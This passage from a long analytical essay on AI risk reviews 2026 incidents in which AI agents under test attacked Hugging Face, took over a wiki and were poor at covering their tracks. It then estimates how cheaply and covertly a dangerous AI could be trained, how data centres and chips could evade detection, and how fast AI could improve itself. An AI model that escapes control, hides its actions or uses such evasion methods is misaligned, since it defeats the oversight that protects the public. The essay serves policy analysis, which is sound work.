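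Their guide of September 2025 said that controlling an AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". A year later, in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, they wrote, "We were too confident that companies would take basic control precautions". They say they paid too little attention to the dangers of developing and testing a model, as opposed to releasing it widely. They also underestimated how uneven AI's progress would be, and so how quickly it could become good at hacking.

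This correction is serious because the original theory says risks arise when people deploy AI, which gives everyone along the chain time to react. The attack on Hugging Face came from models in a test, before most of those people were involved. Narayanan and Kapoor still think known methods would have prevented it, and they want companies to be legally responsible for what their agents do. But they now say control isn't a solved problem, and will keep up with more capable agents only if companies and governments invest enough in it.

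The one success they claim is that trouble appeared gradually. The public learned of the agents' behaviour, and reacted fiercely, while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. But this evidence covers only the incidents that somebody found and disclosed. According to Techdirt, OpenAI seems to have known for many months before the public did that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* compares the incidents to cockroaches, since people who see one usually have more. It also quotes Cotra's worry that the next swarm may hide its tracks better, and that there may be no other warning as clear as this one.

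The rest of the sceptical case holds up better. The incidents didn't show an AI getting lasting power over people, building a weapon or persuading large numbers of people to act against their interests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard hacking as a special case, because agents can do it without human help. Slow adoption still looked plausible in spring 2026, when the journalist Derek Thompson noted that American growth was about average and unemployment was below 5 per cent. Kapoor and Narayanan say he accepted their view of the labour market but rejected their view of the risks. This is consistent, because an AI could change few jobs and still be very good at breaking into computers.

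*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, makes a broader objection. It accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't make AI like earlier technologies. The objection is sound, because electricity also spread gradually, but AI, unlike electricity, has to be tested for honesty.

History may still offer some comfort about institutions. Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* argues that the Morris worm was a lucky accident because it frightened people into preparing for deliberate attacks, and that we should welcome incidents like the one at Hugging Face. After the worm, computer experts set up a permanent emergency response team. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is an open question whether AI companies will change as much, and they consider this a test of their own theory. It is a harder test than the one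 in 1988 because AI companies, unlike Robert Morris, plan to release more capable systems.

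## How large a project a dangerous AI needs and whether it could be hidden

Narayanan and Kapoor are somewhat reassured that trouble with AI agents has so far appeared gradually and in public. That reassurance would not apply to a secret project. Whether a dangerous AI could be built in secret depends on how much it would cost and how visible a project of that size would be. Nobody knows how capable a dangerous AI would have to be, so it helps to start from the largest training run on record and look at what would make a similar one cheaper or easier to hide.

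### What the largest training runs take

According to *Trends in AI*, which the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost has grown 3.5-fold. Better chips explain most of the difference, because a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49 per cent more performance each year (3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2).

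The largest training run that Epoch AI listed in September 2026 was for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. There is no good public estimate for the closed models of 2026. A LessWrong post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, guesses 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a model that is "probably Mythos 5", from the company Anthropic. If compute had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, the largest run of mid-2026 would have taken about twice that guess. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, puts the most expensive known run at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. That figure doesn't account for any runs that companies have kept secret.

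Researchers usually count chips in H100-equivalents, named after a chip that Nvidia released in 2022. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. According to Epoch AI's September figures, the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had 700,000 H100-equivalents, 1.1 gigawatts of power and capital costs of $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. OpenAI's total computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

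Staff numbers are harder to find, since companies rarely say how many people worked on a model. The Chinese company DeepSeek named about 200 people in its technical report on DeepSeek-V3, a strong open-weight model released in December 2024. That count leaves out the thousands of people who design and make the chips.

### One run worked through

A training run the size of Grok 4's takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but in training it spends much of its time waiting for data. At an assumed average of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run takes 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds, or about 350 million chip-hours. If chips rent for $2 an hour, the run costs about $700 million.

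The price is the least certain part of this calculation because rental prices change with demand. At $3 an hour, the run would cost just over $1 billion. At the lower price from a LessWrong commenter, used in the table of brain-based estimates, it would cost $330 million.

Finishing in 100 days would take 145,000 chips. 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, and about 150 according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), by Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser. The run would therefore need around 200 megawatts, as much as 200,000 American homes use. The H100 is an old chip but still a reasonable example, because 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used chips of its generation in December 2025,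 according to the Institute for Progress.

The $700 million pays for one successful run and leaves out failed experiments, salaries and data. The experiments can easily cost more than the run. Epoch's Josh You says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that AI companies are "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" because they want to be sure of a method before they commit to a long and expensive run. If the experiments took three times as much compute as the run, the two together would cost $2.8 billion. DeepSeek said the final training of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, worth $5.6 million at $2 an hour, and that this excluded earlier research and experiments. Many news reports then gave $5.6 million as the cost of the model.

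Renting also means that a cloud company knows about the chips. To avoid this, a project would have to buy and house them itself. At New Carlisle's cost of $50,000 per chip, a site with 145,000 chips would cost about $7 billion. A hidden project could therefore need ten times as much money as one that rents, although it would own the site afterwards.

### How efficiency gains shrink the bill

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute. The table shows what happens to the same 100-day run if the compute it needs falls by a factor of three or six each year. It assumes 1.4 kilowatts per chip and ignores improvements in the chips.

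| Years later | Cost at 3x a year | Chips | Power | Cost at 6x a year | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 million | 145,000 | 200 MW | $700 million | 145,000 | 200 MW |
| 1 | $230 million | 48,000 | 68 MW | $116 million | 24,000 | 34 MW |
| 2 | $77 million | 16,000 | 23 MW | $19 million | 4,000 | 5.6 MW |
| 3 | $26 million | 5,400 | 7.5 MW | $3 million | 670 | 0.9 MW |

After three years, a rich individual could pay for a run that only a few companies could afford at the start. A project could also use fewer chips for longer, but Epoch AI estimates that a run longer than about nine months isn't worthwhile, because a developer who started later with better chips and methods would do better. Stretching the original run to nine months would cut the power it needs from 200 to 75 megawatts.

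The 3x figure is close to the estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024). The paper compared more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute required for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Its range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to gains of 5.3 to 1.8 times a year, so the 6x columns are a fast case, slightly above the top of that range.

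Epoch AI reports a much faster decline in the price of using a model of fixed ability, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the ability. These figures are little help in estimating the cost of training a model from scratch, because that price includes the seller's profit and the cost of the hardware, and a company can cut it by distilling a large model into a small one.

Estimates of training efficiency also differ because researchers choose different tests, and because some improvements help large runs more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues experimented with small models and surveyed other research, and could account for less than a hundredfold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. Much of the difference came from methods that save a larger share of the compute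 as a run gets bigger. A small hidden project might therefore benefit much less from the latest methods than the table suggests.

Frontier spending rises despite these gains because developers use them to build better models instead of cheaper ones. If a company uses five times as much compute each year, and uses it three times as efficiently, its effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A project with a fixed budget would gain only about 4.5-fold a year from better methods and chips, so it would fall further behind even as its own models improved.

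Dangerous abilities will probably appear first in an expensive project and become cheap later. If the danger depends on what an AI can do in absolute terms, such as designing a pathogen, a cheap imitation three years later might be just as dangerous. If it depends on outwitting people who have AI of their own, the imitation would face much stronger opponents. Taking over a society seems to depend mostly on outwitting such people, which is a good reason to worry more about the leading projects than about small ones. Byrnes would reply that a project using an entirely new method might overtake the leaders instead of following them.

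### How much compute counts as dangerous

Grok 4 was trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and has not taken over the world, so that much compute was evidently not enough in 2025. Suppose a dangerous AI needs 20 times as much, or 10²⁸ FLOP, at the same efficiency. If efficiency then tripled every year for three years, the training run would cost $500 million and draw 150 megawatts, which is still a very large project.

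*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for restricting AI internationally, four of which set a numerical limit. The strictest, from MIRI's technical governance team, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the two loosest would ban them above 10²⁷. At $2 a chip-hour, training runs at those limits would cost $1.4 million and $1.4 billion. Anyone drafting a treaty would want a safety margin and room for better methods, so the limits aren't estimates of where danger begins. But they differ by a factor of a thousand even though the people proposing them all fear superintelligence, which shows how little anyone knows about how large a project a dangerous AI needs.

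### Starting from finished weights

A project that starts with a finished model avoids nearly all of these costs. *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (Ben Cottier and colleagues, 2024) found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2026 that the lag had shrunk to a few months. Standard test scores may understate the lag, because developers can train models for the tests or on a stronger model's answers.

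Running such a model takes little money, power or space. The group of 16 chips needed to hold a trillion-weight model would rent for $32 an hour, or $280,000 a year, and draw about 22 kilowatts. Six such groups would fit in a shipping container and run about 40 to 290 copies, depending on how much working memory each copy needed. Adapting the model would also be cheap. The MIRI proposal would limit further training of a finished model to 10²³ FLOP, which costs about $140,000.

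Nobody would notice a shipping container of computers running a few hundred copies of an AI model. But everyone else can download the same weights, and an AI company can run thousands of times as many copies of a better model. A few hundred copies of an older model would therefore be poorly placed to attempt a takeover unless the model was already good enough to acquire more computers. How an escaped AI would pay for its computers is a separate question.

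Theft would remove the lag. The weights of a leading model fill a file of perhaps a few terabytes, and whoever stole it would have the product of the entire project for a tiny fraction of the cost. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how hard a national AI project would be to secure, judges that foreign powers, including China, have probably already penetrated such a project or its likely participants. If that is right, the cost of training protects us much less from governments than from anyone else. A government that stole a model would still need a data centre to use it at scale, and other governments can look for unexplained data centres.

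### Finding the building

Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, which a large site has to remove. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* says "It's hard to hide the massive chillers", and Epoch's researchers estimate a site's capacity by comparing satellite images of this equipment with building permits. The Washington Times (2025) described another survey that listed the addresses and computing capacity of 207 AI data centres in China. Permits alone are not very reliable. Tom's Guide's *How to tell if Big Tech is secretly building* reports that developers often file plans under bland labels such as "Light Industrial". This is one reason the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends images as an independent check.

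Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a data centre becomes hard to hide at roughly 10,000 H100s, or 10 megawatts. A site that size fits in a 2,000-square-metre building but needs cooling towers or large chillers. In the United States, 43 per cent of very large commercial buildings have a cooling tower, compared with only 3 per cent of other commercial buildings, so towers beside a small building look unusual. A site with 1,000 chips could use the same kind of cooling unit as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container.

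The evidence for the 10-megawatt line is thin. Koopmanschap and Barten take it largely from a single program that recognises data centres in satellite images. In its test, the program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Spy agencies can presumably do better, but they would have many more places to check if they looked for smaller sites. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts.

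Satellites could plausibly find a secret project that matched the leaders but miss one that followed a few years behind. Ten thousand H100s could do 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, somewhat more than training GPT-4 took. In the table of efficiency gains, the power needed for the Grok-sized run drops below the 10-megawatt threshold after about 2.7 years if efficiency improves 3x a year, or 20 months if it improves 6x.

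These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might go undetected. A state could build underground or inside a working factory, and it could generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity.

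Hiding a data centre can make it harder to build and run, as Teague and colleagues found when they examined putting one on the seabed. Seawater solves the cooling problem and an ordinary submarine cable can carry 200 megawatts, but maintenance is much harder. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 145,000 would have a fault about every 20 minutes. Technicians can't reach into a sealed capsule to replug a cable, so the owner would have to install a lot of spare equipment. The project would also need a shipyard that could build pressure hulls and one of the perhaps 20 to 30 ships able to lay power cables, and other countries can watch both. Teague and colleagues conclude that the seabed is a less likely hiding place than an underground site or one disguised as industry, and that only a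 rich state would try it.

### Following the chips

A hidden project has to buy its chips, and one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all the advanced ones. Only three firms make the fast memory those chips need. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the MIRI proposal with the strict limits, would therefore start tracing chips from manufacturers' and distributors' sales records. It argues that even a classified government programme probably bought its chips through channels that investigators could trace.

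Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They expect further work to trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That would be the most a hidden cluster could contain, and it is nearly seven times what the Grok-sized run would use. Less is known about where the chips are. Epoch's survey of the largest data centres accounted for only 15 per cent of them.

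American export controls have tested how well chips can be tracked, with mixed results. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. Yet investigators can find even small purchases. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records to identify 56 restricted chips that universities and research institutes had bought as part of larger contracts.

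Governments can also miss plans for very large data centers. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes projects, some in Xinjiang, that people familiar with the US government's investigations hadn't heard of until Bloomberg asked. Those people doubted that any smuggling network could supply so many chips to one country. The later estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips suggests that they were too confident. But that many chips scattered among many buyers are much less dangerous than the same number in one building, which would draw about 900 megawatts and be easy to see.

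The most specific estimate for a covert state project comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to put all their AI chips in data centres that both can inspect. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and a project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that gave its owner a decisive advantage. The reasoning is that compute drives progress and the hidden project would have hardly any. In one branch of the scenario, it has about 500,000 H100-equivalents out of 200 million worldwide.

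A decade would be long enough to catch most projects, but the estimate depends on the hidden team learning little from everyone else's research. If the team could copy the latest methods, it would go much faster. The estimate also assumes an unusually thorough agreement between two rivals, and no such agreement exists. The follow-up post *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the group had different intuitions about covert projects and still have "substantial uncertainty". These caveats make the number of years less reliable than the direction of the result.

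A project could also become harder to find if developers learn to spread one training run over many small sites, as some already do on a modest scale. Each site could then be too small for satellites to recognise. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, notes that whistleblower programmes and records of who has held each chip would still work against a project spread out in this way.

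### Hiding the purpose instead of the building

Nearly all this research is about governments that cheat on a treaty. No such treaty exists, so a private company that wanted to train a dangerous AI could build its data centre openly, as long as it didn't explain what the data centre was for.

Hiding a large training run is fairly easy at the moment. A 100-day run the size of Grok 4's would need about a tenth of xAI's Colossus 2 data centre. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch's researchers say that many sites below 100 megawatts go unreported, and that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who is renting it. Most AI computing power is also held outside the best-known AI companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the combined share of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI at 20 to 30 per cent of the world total at the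 end of 2025.

A company could hide a large AI project behind an ordinary business such as share trading. DeepSeek is a subsidiary of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm, and such firms often run their own data centres, as CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* explains. DeepSeek openly published its methods and weights, but a similar firm could have trained the same model on the same 2,048 chips and published nothing. Outsiders would have assumed that it was using the chips to trade shares.

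Inspectors with access to a site could learn a good deal from its power use. When thousands of chips train one model, they repeatedly calculate together and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls in step. Chips that answer customers' questions, which is called inference, work at different moments, so their combined power use is smoother. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter outside the chips can use this difference to detect training concealed within declared inference work. The test checks the readings continuously without raising more false alarms the longer it runs, and during a long training run it catches most cheating within a day. This is promising for a treaty, but the method depends on the training keeping the chips in step and on inspectors being allowed to install the meter.

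### Staff who talk, and two secret programmes

People can also reveal a secret. Two secret weapons programmes of the twentieth century, both much larger than any basement project, show how much the risk of exposure depends on who is paying attention.

| | Manhattan Project | Biopreparat |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | American atomic bomb | Soviet biological weapons, behind a civilian drug and vaccine business |
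| People | About 130,000 at its peak | More than 30,000, by its former deputy head's account |
| Secrecy | From 1942 until the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 | About 15 years, from the early 1970s to 1989 |
| How rival governments learned | Soviet spies inside the project | A defecting institute director |
| How the public learned | President Truman announced it | Defectors' accounts and a Russian admission in 1992 |

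The Manhattan Project stayed secret from most of the American public and much of its own workforce, who did narrow jobs without knowing what they were for, but the Soviet Union found out about it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets details of the bomb's design. Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist, had guessed in 1942 that the Americans were working on a bomb because their leading scientists had stopped publishing about nuclear fission. A similar sign today would be a group of well-known AI researchers who suddenly changed jobs and stopped publishing, and some verification proposals include monitoring where researchers work.

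American officials also overestimated how well they had protected the Manhattan Project's secrets. They counted more than 1,500 leaks, but the project's 1944 internal history still claimed that prompt action had stopped spies from getting any substantial information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*. An AI company that says nobody has stolen its weights may be making the same mistake.

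Biopreparat is the more worrying case. The Soviet Union set it up shortly after signing the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons, and its institutes did genuine medical work alongside the weapons work. Western governments were suspicious, especially after anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this believable. The programme's scale became clear only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, the deputy head, defected in 1992.

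If Biopreparat employed an average of 20,000 people for 15 years, its staff worked about 300,000 person-years before a defector revealed the program. An AI team of 200 would work only 400 person-years in two years. If leaks per person-year were as rare as they were at Biopreparat, the team's project would almost certainly stay secret over those two years.

But the Soviet rate is a bad guide to how often AI researchers would leak. Biopreparat's staff needed permission to leave the country, faced prison or worse for talking, and often didn't know about the weapons. AI researchers change employers frequently and can call a journalist. If each of the 200 had a 1 per cent chance per year of revealing the project, it would have a 13 per cent chance of staying secret for one year and about a 2 per cent chance of staying secret for two. With a team of 20, the chance of staying secret for the first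 year would be 82 per cent. No historical example fits this case well, partly because a small programme that stayed completely secret would not appear in the historical record.

A modern Manhattan Project for AI would be much too big for this kind of secrecy. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* includes an estimate that a national project spending a similar share of the economy could pay for a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. At the speed assumed for Grok 4, such a run would take 58 million H100s for 100 days, nearly three times as many AI chips as the world has. Everyone would know that the project existed, but they might not know what its AI could do. The government similarly hid the purpose of the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, a town of 75,000 people that it left off the maps.

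## How fast AI could improve itself on existing computers

A government that watches for new data centres and large purchases of chips would miss a company that made its AI far more capable on the chips it already had. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) describe how this might happen. AI systems take over AI research and improve AI software, which makes them better at the research, while the hardware stays the same. "Software" here covers everything except the hardware, including training methods, data, model design and the tools that developers connect to the model.

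Such a speed-up would leave people less time to react. Many proposed rules for AI depend on how much compute a developer uses, and would soon be out of date if the same compute produced much more capable systems. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites an estimate, based on interviews with AI researchers, that progress could become 2 to 20 times faster. At 20 times the present pace, a year of progress would take 18 days, so a month-long safety test would be obsolete before it ended.

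### The feedback loop

If AI could do all the work of human AI researchers, better software would let the same chips run more of these automated researchers, or more capable ones. Doubling the quality of the software would therefore roughly double the labour available for research. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further doubling would take more work than the one before.

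Eth and Davidson compare these two effects using r, the number of times software quality doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If r is above 1, progress keeps accelerating. If it is below 1, progress slows down, which they call a "fizzle".

When r is 2, for example, one doubling of software quality requires total research to grow by a factor of √2, or 1.41. Each doubling therefore takes 1.41 times as much research as the previous one. The labour available has also doubled by then, so the work takes 1.41 ÷ 2, or 71 per cent, as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the previous one. The table assumes, as Eth and Davidson do, that the first doubling takes a month.

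| r | Time for the fifth doubling | Total time to improve 32-fold | Total time to improve 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 480 days | 2.5 years | 84 years |
| 0.7 | 98 days | 10 months | 4.4 years |
| 1 | 30 days | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.4 | 14 days | 105 days | 144 days |
| 2 | 8 days | 84 days | 99 days |
| 3 | 5 days | 73 days | 80 days |

If r stayed at 2, infinitely many doublings would take 102 days. titotal objected to the same kind of curve in the *AI 2027* forecast. It can't hold for long, because any fixed set of chips has a best possible program, and r must fall to zero as the software approaches it. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect that limit to be just above human ability, but nobody knows where it is. A follow-up paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, therefore models the distance to the limit and the size of the first speed-up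 in more detail.

Self-improvement that fizzles out could still be dangerous. With r at 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year. Eth and Davidson consider this roughly comparable to how much the most powerful systems now improve each year from better software and more hardware combined.

### Estimates of r

We can estimate r before AI takes over any research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research has grown. Eth and Davidson rely mainly on work by Epoch AI. For image recognition, Epoch measured research effort by the number of people publishing in the field, and its middle estimate was 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4). Its estimates for less closely related software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing and similar programs learn from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

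Eth and Davidson's best guess for r in present-day AI is 1 to 4. This is higher than most of Epoch's figures because efficiency gains in training leave out some progress. Eth and Davidson think improvements made after training might double r, and new abilities might double it again. These adjustments are plausible, but they are judgements, not measurements, and both make an explosion look more likely.

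All the historical research also took place while computers were getting faster. Researchers may have found so many improvements partly because each new generation of chips let them try things that were impossible before. Eth and Davidson lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware. In the table, a thousandfold improvement takes 84 years at 0.5 and 99 days at 2.

They put the probability of an explosion at 30 to 60 per cent if AI could do all AI research, hardware stayed fixed and nobody intervened. They were reluctant to publish any number, and such a wide range seems right given the data.

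### Whether AI researchers would run out of experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas on computers. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no more chips than before, most of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments. How much this matters depends on whether careful thought can replace experiments.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is high when one input can easily replace another. Call the compute for experiments K and the research labour L, give them equal shares, and set both to 1 at the start. With constant elasticity, research output is

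(½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

If the elasticity σ is less than 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Output can never exceed 2^(σ/(1−σ)), however many researchers there are. The ceiling is 2 when σ is 0.5 and 16 when σ is 0.8. When σ is 1, output is the square root of labour, so it can grow without limit.

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With a million times | Ceiling |
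|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 0.8 | 2.7x | 8.3x | 14x | 16x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 32x | 1,000x | None |
| 2 | 4.3x | 266x | 250,000x | None |

The ceiling limits how fast a company can do research, but it doesn't stop the AI from improving. At the 16x ceiling, a company could do a year's worth of research in 23 days, at least until new ideas became much harder to find. So an elasticity of 0.5 would be reassuring, but 0.8 would still allow a speed-up that few institutions could keep up with.

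Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined staff and research compute between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate was 2.58, which would mean that labour and compute replace each other easily and there is no ceiling.

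They then assumed instead that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's biggest models, and the estimated elasticity dropped to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The two estimates disagree because the price of an operation and the price of a large experiment moved in opposite directions. If an operation becomes half as expensive while the biggest models need ten times as many operations, a near-full-size experiment costs five times as much. Throughout the period, the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. Measured by the price of an operation, compute got cheaper, so the growing share suggests the companies were using it in place of people. Measured by the price of a large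 experiment, it got more expensive, which suggests they paid more because people couldn't replace experiments.

Neither number deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one per company per year, and their headcounts didn't separate researchers from other staff. They also assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which 90 per cent of research and development compute went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, the lower estimate in particular could be badly wrong. The later paper, which Whitfill and Wu also worked on, calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

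Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around a shortage of compute. AI researchers could choose better experiments, catch mistakes before running them, and stop each experiment as soon as the result was clear. They could also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. As software becomes more efficient, an experiment of a given size also needs less compute.

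That last reply is weaker than it looks, because useful experiments may also need to get bigger. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms make experiments and the company's main training runs more efficient in the same proportion, so the number of full-size experiments it can run stays the same. Eth and Davidson partly accept this, writing that if the best model were a GPT-12, researchers might not learn very much from experiments on a model the size of GPT-3.

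### The time it takes to train a new model

If AI has to train a new model at each step of improving itself, and every training run takes months, the process can't finish in weeks. Eth and Davidson think developers would use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90 per cent as long as the one before, the total will be less than 20 months (2 ÷ 0.1), however many runs there are. If each takes 75 per cent as long, the total will be less than eight months.

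Davidson estimates that retraining would make the period between fully automated research and superhuman AI one to three times as long. That delay might be useful. Predictions of an intelligence explosion within weeks depend on AI getting much better through changes that need little or no retraining, such as better tools and prompts. It is far from clear that these changes could produce superintelligence.

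### What companies reported in 2026

Most of the evidence on how much research AI already does comes from AI companies. According to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*, Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026, and that its engineers merged about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a survey of 130 employees, the typical respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic acknowledged that these figures probably overstate the gain.

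In September Anthropic published a more systematic measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which rates tasks from level 0 (no AI) to level 5 (fully autonomous AI). At level 3, AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At level 4, it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that work at level 4 rose from less than 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February to 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

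These figures are self-reported, and Claude models made the assessments. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model chose the level.

OpenAI has made a similar but less detailed claim. In September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay on the automation of AI research, describes OpenAI's plan to run hundreds of thousands of these interns.

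The share of tasks that AI does also doesn't measure how fast research goes. Anthropic's engineers produce more code, but people still need to review it, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this review has become the bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for how much such bottlenecks can limit research. If AI can do a share α of research tasks and has unlimited compute, research capacity can reach at most 1 ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)) times what the human researchers could do alone, where σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for a shortage of work on another.

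With σ at 0.5, automating 26 per cent of tasks could raise capacity by at most 1.8 times. This treats Anthropic's figure as full automation, which is generous because people still supervise the tasks that Claude leads. Automating 90 per cent would raise the ceiling to 100 times, and 99 per cent would raise it to 10,000. So we can infer little from a modest speed-up today about what would happen if AI took over the last few tasks.

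### Whether the loop is strong enough to continue by itself

METR made the best outside check on the companies' claims, spending 11 weeks studying Anthropic's progress using confidential research, interviews and data on unreleased models. According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, a Romanian news report, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that larger training runs didn't explain the change. It estimated that AI might be responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but stressed that the figure was uncertain. It also found that AI couldn't yet make very large, fully autonomous contributions to the essential stages of training.

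If METR is right, part of the loop is already working. But progress can almost double in speed and then stop accelerating. AI companies also keep adding staff and chips, while a software explosion would have to continue without more of either.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how far AI self-improvement is from sustaining its own acceleration. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single scale, and concluded that acceleration can sustain itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

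The 15 per cent comes from multiplying three quantities, whose product has to be greater than 1:

1. The return on research is about 1, because research effort and software efficiency have both roughly tripled each year.
2. The effect of efficiency on ability is about 6.5, judging by how index scores rise with training compute.
3. The effect of ability on research effort is unknown, so it would have to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or 0.15.

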